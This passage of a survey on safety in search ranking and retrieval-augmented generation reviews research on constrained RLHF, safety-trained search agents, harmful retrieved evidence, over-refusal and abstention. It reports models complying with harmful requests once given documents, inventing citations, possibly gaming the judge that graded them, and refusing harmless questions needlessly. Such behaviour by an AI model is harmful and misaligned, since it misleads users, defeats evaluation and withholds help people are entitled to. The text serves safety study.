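Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues introduced for training chatbots, uses the same kind of constraint. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers for helpfulness and for safety, and two models learn to predict these judgements as a helpfulness score $r$ and a safety score $g$. Training then changes the language model π to solve

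$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[g(x,y)]\ge 0$$

Here $x$ is a question and $y$ is the model's answer. The KL term penalises the model for drifting too far from its original version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and β sets the size of that penalty. A multiplier λ rises when average safety falls below the limit.

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, criticise Safe RLHF as complex and unstable, and warn that it often produces models that are harmless but unhelpful. They start from the fact that the best model under the constraint gives each answer a probability proportional to

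$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r+\lambda g)/\beta}$$

Engineers can train for helpfulness and then for safety, or the reverse, and in theory reach the same model, because the exponential of a sum is a product. In tests on Alpaca-7B, a small language model, this stepwise method beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Applying the formula to a ranker shows a limit of the parallel. Suppose the possible answers are a fixed list of passages, all equally likely at the start, and safety is the negative of the harm score $h$. Each passage then has a probability proportional to $e^{(r-\lambda h)/\beta}$, so the most likely passage is the one with the highest $r-\lambda h$, which is the ordinary weighted score. With perfect relevance and harm scores, constrained training would therefore do no better than ranking by a weighted score with the same λ. Any advantage has to come from learning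 better estimates of relevance and harm.

A language model has more freedom than a ranker because it can write a new answer. Given the seizure list without its heading, a language model could write "Don't hold the person down", while a ranker can only show the list or choose another passage.

A language model can also refuse to answer, but a ranker can't unless engineers add "no answer" as a candidate. The theory assumes that at least one solution meets the safety limit by some margin, and Wachi and colleagues point out that a very cautious language model easily does. If a ranker's collection contains too few safe passages to meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing until relevance hardly affects the ranking.

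Training with a multiplier can also cycle without settling. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) explain why with a simple contest. One side adjusts $x$ to increase the product $xy$, and the other adjusts $y$ to decrease it. The balance point is (0, 0). If the pair starts at (1, 0) and the step size is 0.1, the first update moves it to (1, −0.1), and every update takes it about 0.5% further from the balance point.

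The average over all the steps still settles down in suitable cases, but a company deploys only the last version of its model. The 2026 paper addresses this by predicting the next step and correcting for it, and proves that the last version ends up near the best solution under certain assumptions. Mahapatra and colleagues saw similar swings in several of their rankers and reduced them by averaging the weights from successive steps.

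### Training search agents for safety

A search agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and may search again before it answers. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that searching makes such a model more likely to help with harmful requests, such as "How do I kidnap someone in New York?". On one set of harmful prompts, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 gave harmful answers 16.2% of the time without search and 29.1% with it. Training the model only for correct answers raised the figure to 32.4%.

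To prevent this, Zhan and colleagues mixed 79,168 ordinary questions with 12,204 harmful prompts and trained the agent with three rewards:

- For an ordinary question, a correct answer earned 1 point.
- For a harmful prompt, an unsafe answer cost 1.5 points. A safe answer earned 1 to 4 points for how much legitimate help it gave, such as explaining the law.
- Each search query that the agent wrote for a harmful prompt also had a reward. A safe query earned 1 point and an unsafe one cost 3.5, multiplied by a weight of 0.01. Later queries counted slightly less.

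For harmful prompts, the researchers then halved the total. One safe query followed by a safe answer with a helpfulness of 3 scored 0.5 × (3 + 0.01), or about 1.5. One unsafe query followed by an unsafe answer scored 0.5 × (−1.5 − 0.035), or about −0.77.

The researchers compared this training with two filters added to the agent trained only for correct answers. One filter skipped unsafe searches, and the other removed unsafe documents. The first three columns show the share of harmful answers on three sets of harmful prompts. WildTeaming's prompts use tricks such as role-play to get past a model's safeguards. The last column shows accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions.

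| 7B agent | Redteaming Resistance | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correct answers only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| Same agent, unsafe searches blocked | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 54.6% |
| Same agent, unsafe documents removed | 31.7% | 35.2% | 85.7% | 55.1% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% |
| SafeSearch without the query reward | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 54.7% |

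SafeSearch cut harmful answers by more than 90% without losing accuracy, while the filters had very little effect. The query reward helped despite its very small weight. Without it, the agent ran searches for 42% of the prompts in the first set, compared with 22% for the full version and 73% for the agent trained only for correct answers. The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to 49% of the WildTeaming prompts.

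These results are weak evidence against filtering passages for ordinary readers. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which probably contains few documents that a filter would need to remove. Much of the harm came from the language model itself, which gave harmful answers to 82% of the WildTeaming prompts without searching. The test also measured whether the agent helped people with harmful aims, not whether someone with an innocent question about burns got bad advice.

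*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and tested a method that corrects individual steps. The method explores many ways an agent could break a harmful request into innocent-looking searches, then finds the first risky step in each. The model writes a safer alternative to that step and learns to prefer it. The loss has the same form as the pairwise ranking loss, with two possible actions in place of two passages.

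The table shows the average share of harmful answers over the same three sets of prompts.

| Agent | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.1% | 27.3% |
| Same agent, unsafe searches filtered | 43.5% | 20.5% |
| Same agent, unsafe documents filtered | 45.4% | 22.2% |
| SafeSearch, retrained by Shen and colleagues | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| COMPASS | 18.0% | 14.6% |

COMPASS did best with both models, but SafeSearch did worse than either filter with Llama. The comparison is slightly uneven because the filters ran on an untrained agent, while SafeSearch also trained for correct answers, which tends to increase harm. The filters also made the agent up to 11.6 times slower on one set of prompts.

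The two papers report very different results for SafeSearch. Its average with the Qwen model was 1.4% in the original tests and 20.0% in the repetition. With two other language models as judges, Shen and colleagues got 29.2% and 31.7%. Zhan and colleagues had used the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, to assign rewards and to grade the results, so their agent may have learned to score well with that judge in particular. Differences in the retraining could also explain part of the gap. COMPASS still had the lowest rate with every judge, but no single percentage in these tests is reliable.

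Both papers compare filters with trained agents on the same prompts, but neither tests a reranker that ranks unsafe documents lower. The models are small and date from 2024, so a current model might give far fewer harmful answers to begin with.

In retrieval-augmented generation, rerankers built on large language models are typically trained for relevance or for the quality of the final answer, according to *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026). *InfoGain-RAG* (2025) trains a reranker with two losses, one that separates helpful documents from harmful ones and one that puts the most helpful first. Here, a harmful document is one that makes the language model's answer worse, not one that could injure a reader. The same two losses could work with safety labels if there were enough of them.

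### Objections and replies

Safety labels are far scarcer than the relevance labels used to train monoT5. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) selected TREC health questions that had both clearly helpful and clearly harmful documents. Only 22 questions from 2020 and 27 from 2021 qualified, with 296 harmful documents between them. Matching every helpful document with every harmful one for the same question would give very roughly 2,500 pairs, but those pairs would cover only 49 questions. A ranker trained on them could easily memorise that ice is bad for burns without learning to recognise bad advice on other topics.

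Language models can produce more labels, and even a fairly small number may help. In one test, COMPASS cut harmful answers on the first set from 37.3% to 18.1% using 500 harmful prompts, and to 14.1% using 2,000. But those labels concerned harmful requests, which a language model can often recognise from the text alone. Labelling medical advice requires knowing whether the treatment works. If the labelling model labels warnings as bad advice, the ranker will learn to rank warnings lower.

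Clicks are much more plentiful than expert labels, but a system trained to get more clicks may favour results that grab attention over more relevant ones. Cheng and colleagues give this as an illustration and did not measure it. An alarming health claim probably attracts clicks because it grabs attention, in which case training on clicks would raise its rank while the safety loss lowered it. Engineers can reduce the conflict by using human grades for relevance and giving clicks the lowest priority.

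Joint training also makes the trade-off harder to inspect. A reranker with separate scores for relevance and harm can show which one lowered a page's rank, but a jointly trained ranker gives only one number. Setting an explicit limit helps, because outsiders can read the limit and test whether the ranker meets it. Engineers could also train one network to output separate relevance and harm scores. That would make the trade-off visible again, but someone would have to combine the two scores, which raises calibration problems.

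Finally, the ranker may need retraining when the safety policy changes. This need not take much computing time. Shen and colleagues used about 22 hours of graphics-processor time to train COMPASS, compared with 175 for their version of SafeSearch. Wachi and colleagues adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety without retraining, by merging models they have already trained. Mahapatra and colleagues show how to search from an existing ranker for one that does better on every goal, which would make regular updates easier.

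These shortcuts work when a company wants to strengthen or relax a kind of safety that the model has already learned. They don't help with a new hazard, such as a new version of the penny challenge, because it has no labels yet, but a filter can block a dangerous page as soon as someone reports it.

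## What changes when a language model writes the answer from the passages?

Unlike a reranker, a language model that writes the answer can add a warning, leave one out, combine several passages or refuse. Given a sound first-aid page, for example, it might drop the line about when to call an ambulance. The answer can therefore be safer or more dangerous than any of the passages it draws on.

### Health questions with misleading evidence

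*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* used its 49 TREC health questions to test how far models follow a bad source. Six models answered each question without a document and then with a single page. Some pages were helpful, some gave incorrect advice, and others were fabricated by a language model to argue for the wrong answer. For the 2021 questions, the incorrect pages were a hard test because TREC's assessors had rated their credibility as good or excellent.

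The table shows how often each model's answer agreed with the medical evidence on the 27 questions from 2021, in their original wording.

| Model | No document | Helpful page | Incorrect page | Fabricated page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |
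| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

Every model answered more than 92% of the questions correctly with one helpful page and fewer than 44% with one incorrect page. Most of the models could answer most of the questions correctly without a page, but they usually followed the page they were given. The differences between models in the first column mean little, since each question is worth almost four percentage points. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily misled by incorrect pages.

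The models were misled less often on 22 questions about COVID-19. When given an incorrect page, GPT-5 gave the right answer 80.2% of the time and GPT-4.1 70.3%. The researchers suggest that developers had trained the models more heavily against misinformation about the pandemic than against claims such as duct tape curing warts.

The wording of the question also mattered. When the question assumed the wrong answer, GPT-4.1's accuracy without documents fell from 88.9% to 66.7%. Adding a helpful page raised it to 93.0%, so good evidence largely offset the effect of the wording.

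Real systems supply several passages, and the mix of helpful and misleading ones affects the answer. When GPT-4.1 received eight helpful passages followed by two misleading ones, it often answered every question correctly. When it received eight fabricated passages followed by two helpful ones, it was right only 4% of the time on the 2021 questions, even when the wording favoured the right answer. With two pages, one helpful and one misleading, the order made little difference.

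The researchers also used monoT5 to choose the ten passages. More than nine in ten of its choices were machine-written misleading text, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 2021 questions fell to 13.0%. This result exaggerates the everyday risk because machine-written misleading pages made up about three-quarters of the collection, with six for every helpful page.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) examined how models express their errors, using 100 questions about common misconceptions, some of them on health. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly without documents. Given three false passages, it got 57% of those 74 wrong. It also got 38% of them wrong when given three Wikipedia passages that should have supported the right answer.

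Many of the errors in that second figure were probably non-answers. Software had picked the Wikipedia passages, so some may not have contained the answer, and any reply that failed to give the correct fact counted as wrong. Yigit-Sert also rated the confidence of each wrong answer by hand, from 0 for hedged to 2 for assertive. GPT-4o's errors averaged 1.6 points higher with the false passages than with the Wikipedia ones. Because the scale stops at 2, the errors with Wikipedia passages must have averaged 0.4 or less, so most were hedged. The errors from false passages were firm statements, which give a reader no reason to check.

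### Omissions and vague wording

An answer can also go wrong when its sources are sound. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports an expert evaluation of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. The retrieved passages covered 40.7% of the statements an adequate answer needed, but the passages the models cited covered only 30.6% and 22.1%, respectively. Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. Sometimes a model left out essential information that it had included when answering without documents.

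An early mistake can misdirect the search. In one child's case, the initial reasoning favoured parvovirus, a common childhood infection, so the system searched for passages about parvovirus and found none about the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection.

*Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) describes subtler failures. A model may replace a source's exact figure with a vague adjective that suggests a different level of risk, or cite a decades-old projection when the patient needs current statistics. The answer still reads like a careful summary of evidence, and a filter that checked the source page for harm would find nothing wrong with the page.

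Old evidence can also contradict new evidence. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) tested five models on medicine questions drawn from the headings of Australian consumer leaflets, and gave them research abstracts from different years. It concludes that choosing passages by their similarity to the question is not enough, and recommends filters that check for contradictions. Such a filter has to compare passages with one another, because an outdated abstract may look reasonable by itself.

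### Harmful requests and safe documents

The people in those experiments wanted correct information, but when a request is harmful, even a harmless document can make an unsafe answer more likely. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, sent 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question. They used the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 to label the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when they had documents. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

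The documents were the most obvious possible cause of the unsafe answers, so An and colleagues had two language models check them. They counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if both models flagged the same paragraph. By this measure, 94.7% of the sets were safe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models tested.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
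|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents did more damage each time they appeared, but they appeared rarely. About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed safe documents.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. In some, the model used a document's information for a new purpose, such as drawing on a page about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In others, the model added harmful details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources. Even one document changed the models' behaviour,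 and more documents tended to make it worse.

Gemma-7B seems to be an exception mainly because it was bad at the task. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it was right 42.5% of the time, while every other model scored at least 63%. It also refused 22.2% of those questions, often after wrongly concluding that the documents had no relevant information. If a test counts only harmful answers, a model that cannot find an answer will look safe.

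### RAG-Safety-Bench

An and colleagues relied on a search engine, so they could not control whether a document contained the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, supplied the documents directly. Their test has 346 harmful questions in 20 categories, including violent crime, fraud, weapons and self-harm. A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles that contained at least part of the answer. Each question appears under four conditions:

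- **No documents:** the model answers from its own knowledge.
- **Answer-bearing page:** the model gets the Wikipedia article with the answer.
- **On-topic pages:** the model gets articles on the same subject that do not contain the answer.
- **Random pages:** the model gets articles on unrelated, harmless subjects, such as birds or botanical gardens.

In the three conditions with documents, the model had instructions to answer only from them. The table shows how often five open models gave the specific information requested.

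| Model | No documents | Answer-bearing page | On-topic pages | Random pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models answered harmful questions far more often when given a document containing the answer than when given no documents, even though the source was Wikipedia, which many engineers would treat as safe. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1 withheld the answer more often than the others. Weaker reading comprehension does not explain this, since every model answered at least 82% of a separate set of harmless questions correctly when it had the right page.

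These figures measure accuracy, not harm. An answer can contain the requested fact and do little damage, or miss it and still offer dangerous advice. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore ran three safety classifiers on each response and used the majority result. Across all models and conditions, about 24% of responses were accurate, but the classifiers flagged only 17%. Some of the accurate responses that were not flagged probably should have been. In others, the model had labelled the information as educational and then given it in detail.

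Agreement between the classifiers was only moderate. One rarely flagged answers about fraud and financial crime, while another was less sensitive to answers about assault. The broad pattern was the same across classifiers, and every model gave the highest share of harmful answers when it had the page containing the answer. In that condition, Ministral and Qwen also gave more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm, where the person asking may be the one at risk.

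Random pages produced the fewest harmful answers, but not necessarily because the models had become more careful. In many of the refusals, the models replied that the documents did not cover the subject. Without documents, Phi-4 refused one request as inappropriate and suggested contacting the local authorities. With random pages, it replied to the same request only that the documents were about gardening. The second refusal depends on what the search finds. Gemma's accuracy was 2.0% with random pages, but a better search could bring up the page that raises it to 74.9%.

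When the pages were on topic but lacked the answer, the share of harmful answers from Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly its level without documents, or fell below it. Phi-4's share was slightly above that level but still low, and only Qwen's was clearly above it. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the information, then gave harmful advice anyway.

### Pages that argue against the request

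*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a stronger effect from on-topic pages. The study paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and graded each page on a scale from opposing the behaviour to directly enabling it. Eight open models fetched a page and then answered. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Page the model fetched | Mean harmfulness |
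|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Off-topic | 1.72 |
| On-topic, all pages | 2.66 |
| On-topic, opposing the behaviour | 2.25 |
| On-topic, neutral | 2.71 |
| On-topic, directly enabling the behaviour | 2.91 |

Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised the average by 0.45 points. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B refused to write a propaganda claim when it had no page. After fetching an article that debunked the claim, it wrote the claim as fact and added citations that the article did not contain.

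The harmful material seems to come mostly from the models' own training. When an opposing page had made two Qwen models more harmful, close to 90% of the three-word sequences in their answers did not occur in the page. Nawal and colleagues also found that the probability of Qwen-2.5-7B beginning its answer with a refusal was 83% without a page and 18% with an opposing page. When they replaced the page's terms for the dangerous subject with neutral ones but kept its warnings, the probability rose to 65%. The page's subject apparently weakened the refusal, and the warnings did little to restore it.

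The "off-topic" pages covered other risky subjects, such as malware for cash machines and an illegal drug. Their low score suggests that dangerous text alone does not cause the effect, and that the page has to match the request.

The order of events also made some difference. The average fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when the model fetched the page in response to a neutral instruction and saw the harmful request only afterwards. Nawal and colleagues think a model is less likely to refuse once it has begun to act on a request.

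Opposing pages had a much smaller effect on some commercial models. The effect was positive in all six that Nawal and colleagues tested, but it was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For two Gemini models, it was 0.39 and 0.61 points.

### Why the results differ

The studies all found that a page containing the answer is dangerous and that a page on another subject is not, but their results differ for harmless text on the same subject. An et al. and Nawal et al. found that such text usually made answers worse, while RAG-Safety-Bench found this clearly in only one of five models.

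Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Both 2026 studies tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, opposing pages changed Gemma's score by −0.05, Llama's by +0.17 and Qwen's by +0.93. Only Qwen's change was statistically reliable. RAG-Safety-Bench also flagged only Qwen of the three, so the studies nearly agree on these models. The higher average in Nawal and colleagues' study comes largely from its four Qwen models.

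The studies also define a safe document differently. In RAG-Safety-Bench, a language model checked that none of the on-topic pages contained the answer. An and colleagues asked whether a paragraph was harmful, and an encyclopedia entry could pass that test and still supply a useful part of the answer. Some of their safe documents may therefore have been more like the pages in RAG-Safety-Bench that did contain the answer.

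The type of request probably also matters. The questions in RAG-Safety-Bench ask for particular facts from an article. If the fact is missing, a model told to use only the documents can easily decline to answer. The other two studies included requests to write something, such as a misleading speech, which a model can do without any particular fact. RAG-Safety-Bench deliberately excluded such requests. It also excluded medical advice, so its percentages don't apply directly to questions about burns or medicines.

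Running all three sets of requests on the same models with the same documents would show how much each explanation contributes, but nobody has done this yet. Until someone does, a designer cannot assume that a model that reliably refuses harmful requests without documents will still refuse them when given documents. RAG-Safety-Bench found that Qwen was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe with either kind of on-topic page.

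### What a passage filter misses

Filtering passages one at a time can still help people who ask ordinary questions. On the 2021 health questions, every model answered correctly less than half the time when its only source was an incorrect page. A filter that removed that page would have left the models to answer from their own knowledge, which was more accurate. Filtering helps less when most of the other passages are good, since GPT-4.1 then tended to answer correctly anyway.

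Such a filter does much less against harmful requests. Nawal and colleagues ran the classifier Llama Guard 3 on each web page separately. It flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled the harmful behaviour and 18.8% of those that opposed it. A stricter filter might catch more of the enabling pages but also remove more of the opposing ones, which give safety advice to everyone else. In the tests of search agents in the previous section, removing unsafe documents also made little or only moderate difference.

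Shortening the pages did not solve the problem either. When six of the models received only the five most relevant chunks of each page, their answers were almost as harmful as with the full page. Summaries removed about a third of the harmfulness that the full page added compared with no page. Both methods keep the page's subject, and chunking selects the parts closest to the harmful request.

A check can also consider the request and the page together. Given both, Llama Guard 3 flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. But it flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests when it saw them without a page, so adding the page only made the harmful requests harder to detect. When the researchers replaced each request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, the rate dropped to 35.0%. Nawal and colleagues treat this as a gap in the defence, but it is only partly one,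 because almost half of those pages argued against the harmful behaviour, and summarising a safety page is a reasonable request.

Checking the finished answer worked best. The share of answers that scored 3 or more fell from 46.4% to 5.1% with a fetched page, and from 24.6% to 3.6% without one. But with a page, the check had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%, about three times the rate without one, and would have turned many acceptable answers into refusals.

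A classifier of this kind looks for content such as weapons, crime and self-harm. It would be unlikely to block an overview with advice that someone with pancreatic cancer should avoid fatty food, because it looks like ordinary dietary advice. To catch it, the check would need medical evidence and have to account for the patient's illness.

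## When is it better to show no answer?

When every candidate looks risky, a system can abstain. Google does this when it withdraws a snippet or an AI Overview and leaves the links. Abstention prevents harm from bad answers, but it also withholds good ones, and some readers then turn to worse sources.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a good answer brings the reader a benefit B, a harmful one causes a loss L, and the passage has an accurate harm score h. On average, showing the passage is worth

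$$(1-h)B-hL$$

If showing nothing is worth zero, the system should show the passage whenever this amount is positive, which means whenever

$$h<\frac{B}{B+L}$$

If L equals B, the limit is 50%. If L is twenty times B, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At that limit, the first-aid steps in the five-passage seizure example (3%) would pass, and the folk remedy (45%) and the list without its heading (60%) would fail. If L is a hundred times B, the limit drops to about 1%, so even the first-aid steps fail and someone watching a seizure gets nothing useful.

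That outcome is plainly wrong, because silence is not worth zero in an emergency. Let V be the value of whatever happens to the reader after the system shows nothing. V is negative if the reader ends up worse off. The rule becomes

$$h<\frac{B-V}{B+L}$$

The table applies it to four invented cases in which L is twenty times B.

| What the reader does after seeing no answer | V | Show the passage if h is below |
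|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and loses nothing | 0 | 4.8% |
| Nothing, and the delay in first aid costs 4B | −4B | 23.8% |
| Follows another website, whose advice is harmful 10% of the time | −1.1B | 10% |
| Calls a nurse, whose advice is harmful 1% of the time | 0.79B | 1% |

In the last two cases, the limit equals the harm rate of the alternative, so a passage is worth showing if it is safer than what the reader would otherwise use. But reaching the nurse takes time. If the wait harms the reader as much as a good answer would help, the limit rises from 1% to 5.8%, and the first-aid steps are within the limit again.

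The experiment by Pogacar and colleagues gives a rough idea of B and L for ordinary medical searches. Mostly correct results raised the share of right answers by 22 percentage points, and mostly incorrect ones lowered it by 20. If only the number of right answers matters, results are worth showing as long as the chance of a mostly incorrect page is below 22/42, or about 52%. A much stricter limit makes sense only if some wrong decisions do far more harm than a right one does good, as when a patient gives up an effective cancer drug.

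V is the hardest quantity to measure. A search company can see what people search for next, but not whether they phoned a doctor or gave up. The rule also needs harm scores that are well calibrated around the limit.

### Predicting harm from the query

A search engine could prepare for dangerous results if it could recognise a risky query before searching. Carrera, Fernández-Pichel and Losada tested this in *Query Harmfulness Prediction (QHP)* by trying to predict each query's harmful compatibility score, the measure used at TREC. They compared their predictions with the actual scores for the search method BM25 and for MiniLM, a neural reranker that reorders BM25's top 100 results.

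Some of their predictors were standard formulas that estimate how well a search will work from how common the query's words are. Others were ratings from GPT-4o, which scored each query from 1 to 5 for ambiguity, polarisation, misinformation, conflicting information and overall controversy. They also tried a classifier that checks whether a question is well formed, but it helped little.

The researchers used the TREC health collections from 2021 and 2022 and a 2016 collection from CLEF, a European series of search evaluations. The table gives the best correlation for each collection, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

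| Collection | Best predictor | BM25 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2021 | GPT-4o's rating for conflicting information | 0.369 | 0.353 |
| TREC 2022 | GPT-4o's rating for ambiguity | 0.445 | 0.312 |
| CLEF 2016 | Word formula (max SCQ) | 0.369 | 0.286 |

The word formula predicts whether a search will find relevant pages. It probably did well on the CLEF collection because more than half of the relevant documents there counted as harmful, so predicting relevance also helped predict harm. In the TREC collections, harmful documents were much rarer, and GPT-4o's ratings worked better.

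These correlations are too weak for deciding when to withhold an answer. A correlation of 0.445 accounts for only about 20% of the variation between queries. If the predictions and the actual scores both follow a bell curve with that correlation, and a search engine withholds answers for the fifth of queries with the highest predictions, only about 40% of those queries would be among the worst fifth. The other 60% would lose their answers needlessly. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the table shows the best of 13 predictors, chosen after the fact, and the best predictor was different each time.

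Carrera and colleagues call the correlations "relatively modest" but find it encouraging that predictions were more reliable for queries whose results were very harmful. This helps less than it seems to, because predictions varied widely for queries with few harmful results, and many of those queries got high predictions of harm. A working system has only the prediction to go on, so it can't separate these false alarms from queries whose results really are harmful.

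The method would also miss some known failures. GPT-4o would probably not rate the query "had a seizure now what" as controversial, because medical sources agree on what to do and the danger came from how Google's software excerpted the page.

Predictions of this quality could still be useful where a mistake does little harm. Carrera and colleagues suggest warning the user, proposing a different wording or sending the query to a search system with stronger safeguards. A false alarm would then waste a little time or attention, but the user would still get an answer.

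### Needless refusals

A language model can abstain by refusing to answer, and dangerous text among the retrieved passages can make it refuse an innocent question. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built RAGRefuse to test this. It pairs each question with three, five or seven passages, in different mixtures of harmless and harmful text. In one example, someone asks for the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain. Two of the passages cover this properly, and the third offers a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

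Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen 1.5 7B refused 4.7%. In the more detailed analysis, a Llama model's refusals increased steeply with the number of harmful passages. It refused chemistry questions most often, followed by medicine and law. Filtering out the harmful passages first might therefore prevent many needless refusals, though Maskey and colleagues didn't test this.

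They instead changed the model's behaviour while it was writing. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, for harmless questions it answered and harmless questions it refused. They then subtracted the average for the refused questions from the average for the answered ones. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations pushes the model towards answering. Needless refusals fell to 4.3% for Llama and to zero for Qwen.

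These results cover only the harmless questions. Maskey and colleagues state that the models still refused harmful requests, but they give no figures for this, and pushing a model towards answering could easily weaken those refusals too. They also chose the method's settings using some of the test questions. Finally, they counted any direct answer as a success, however inaccurate, so even a bad answer to the chest-pain question would have improved the score.

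### Harm by omission

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, estimated the harm of giving no medical advice. They prepared 100 cases based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much harm could result from taking or omitting each one. The researchers then checked which actions AI systems recommended.

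Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Recommending nothing could have done so in 37% of cases, more than any model tested. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an important test. Four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest error rates, so retrieval can make answers safer when the sources are good.

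The 37% reflects the harm of doing nothing for the patient, which differs from the harm of showing no answer, because a doctor who gets no answer from an AI can ask a colleague. These patients also had problems that their doctors could not resolve alone, so inaction was riskier for them than for most people who look up a symptom. The grading was also strict, often counting an action as omitted when the model had implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Even so, a harm score based only on what an answer contains would miss most of the severe errors in this study.

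Gringras (2026) argues in *IatroBench* that training can make models too cautious, just as malpractice law makes doctors order unnecessary tests. If training penalizes harmful statements heavily, barely penalizes omissions and slightly rewards refusals, an uncertain model does best by refusing. In the break-even rule, this is equivalent to adding a bonus for silence that doesn't benefit the reader. When L is twenty times B, a bonus of half of B lowers the limit from 4.8% to 2.4%.

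### The French poison centres

Referring users elsewhere is a mild form of abstention, but it can overload the service they are sent to. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes this happening at France's eight poison centres. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, said its activity had surged, at times by more than 100%, since Google introduced AI Overviews in France on 23 July.

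At least half of the callers mentioned that they had consulted Google, ChatGPT or a similar tool. Some apologised for calling about something that seemed minor, and said the AI had frightened them and given them the number. People asked whether they could eat a yoghurt a day past its date, or a salad that had contained a slug.

In July and August, calls rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille, where the increase later reached 140%. On busy evenings, the Marseille centre gets 40 calls an hour on its only line, which hospital doctors also use when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. The centre's director, Katharina Von Fabeck, warned that waiting could have serious consequences for such patients, though the report does not describe a case in which it did.

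These figures come from the centres themselves, which have asked the government for another €2 million a year, and there is no comparison group. But the timing and the callers' explanations both point to AI answers as a major cause.

The break-even rule leaves out harm to other callers, because V covers only what happens to the reader. Calling a toxicologist about a yoghurt is very safe for the reader, but it can keep a doctor from getting through about an antidote. A designer should therefore count this harm when comparing a referral with a direct answer. For the yoghurt, a direct answer is clearly better.

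The centres are considering a recorded message asking people without symptoms to call back during office hours. They would also like AI systems to stop always recommending a call, but Noovo Info reports that Google, Mistral AI and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude had not replied to a request for better answers. Discouraging calls is also risky, and *Google et ChatGPT* (Yophy, 2026) stresses that the centres' alert should not deter anyone who really suspects a poisoning.

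### One question, different readers

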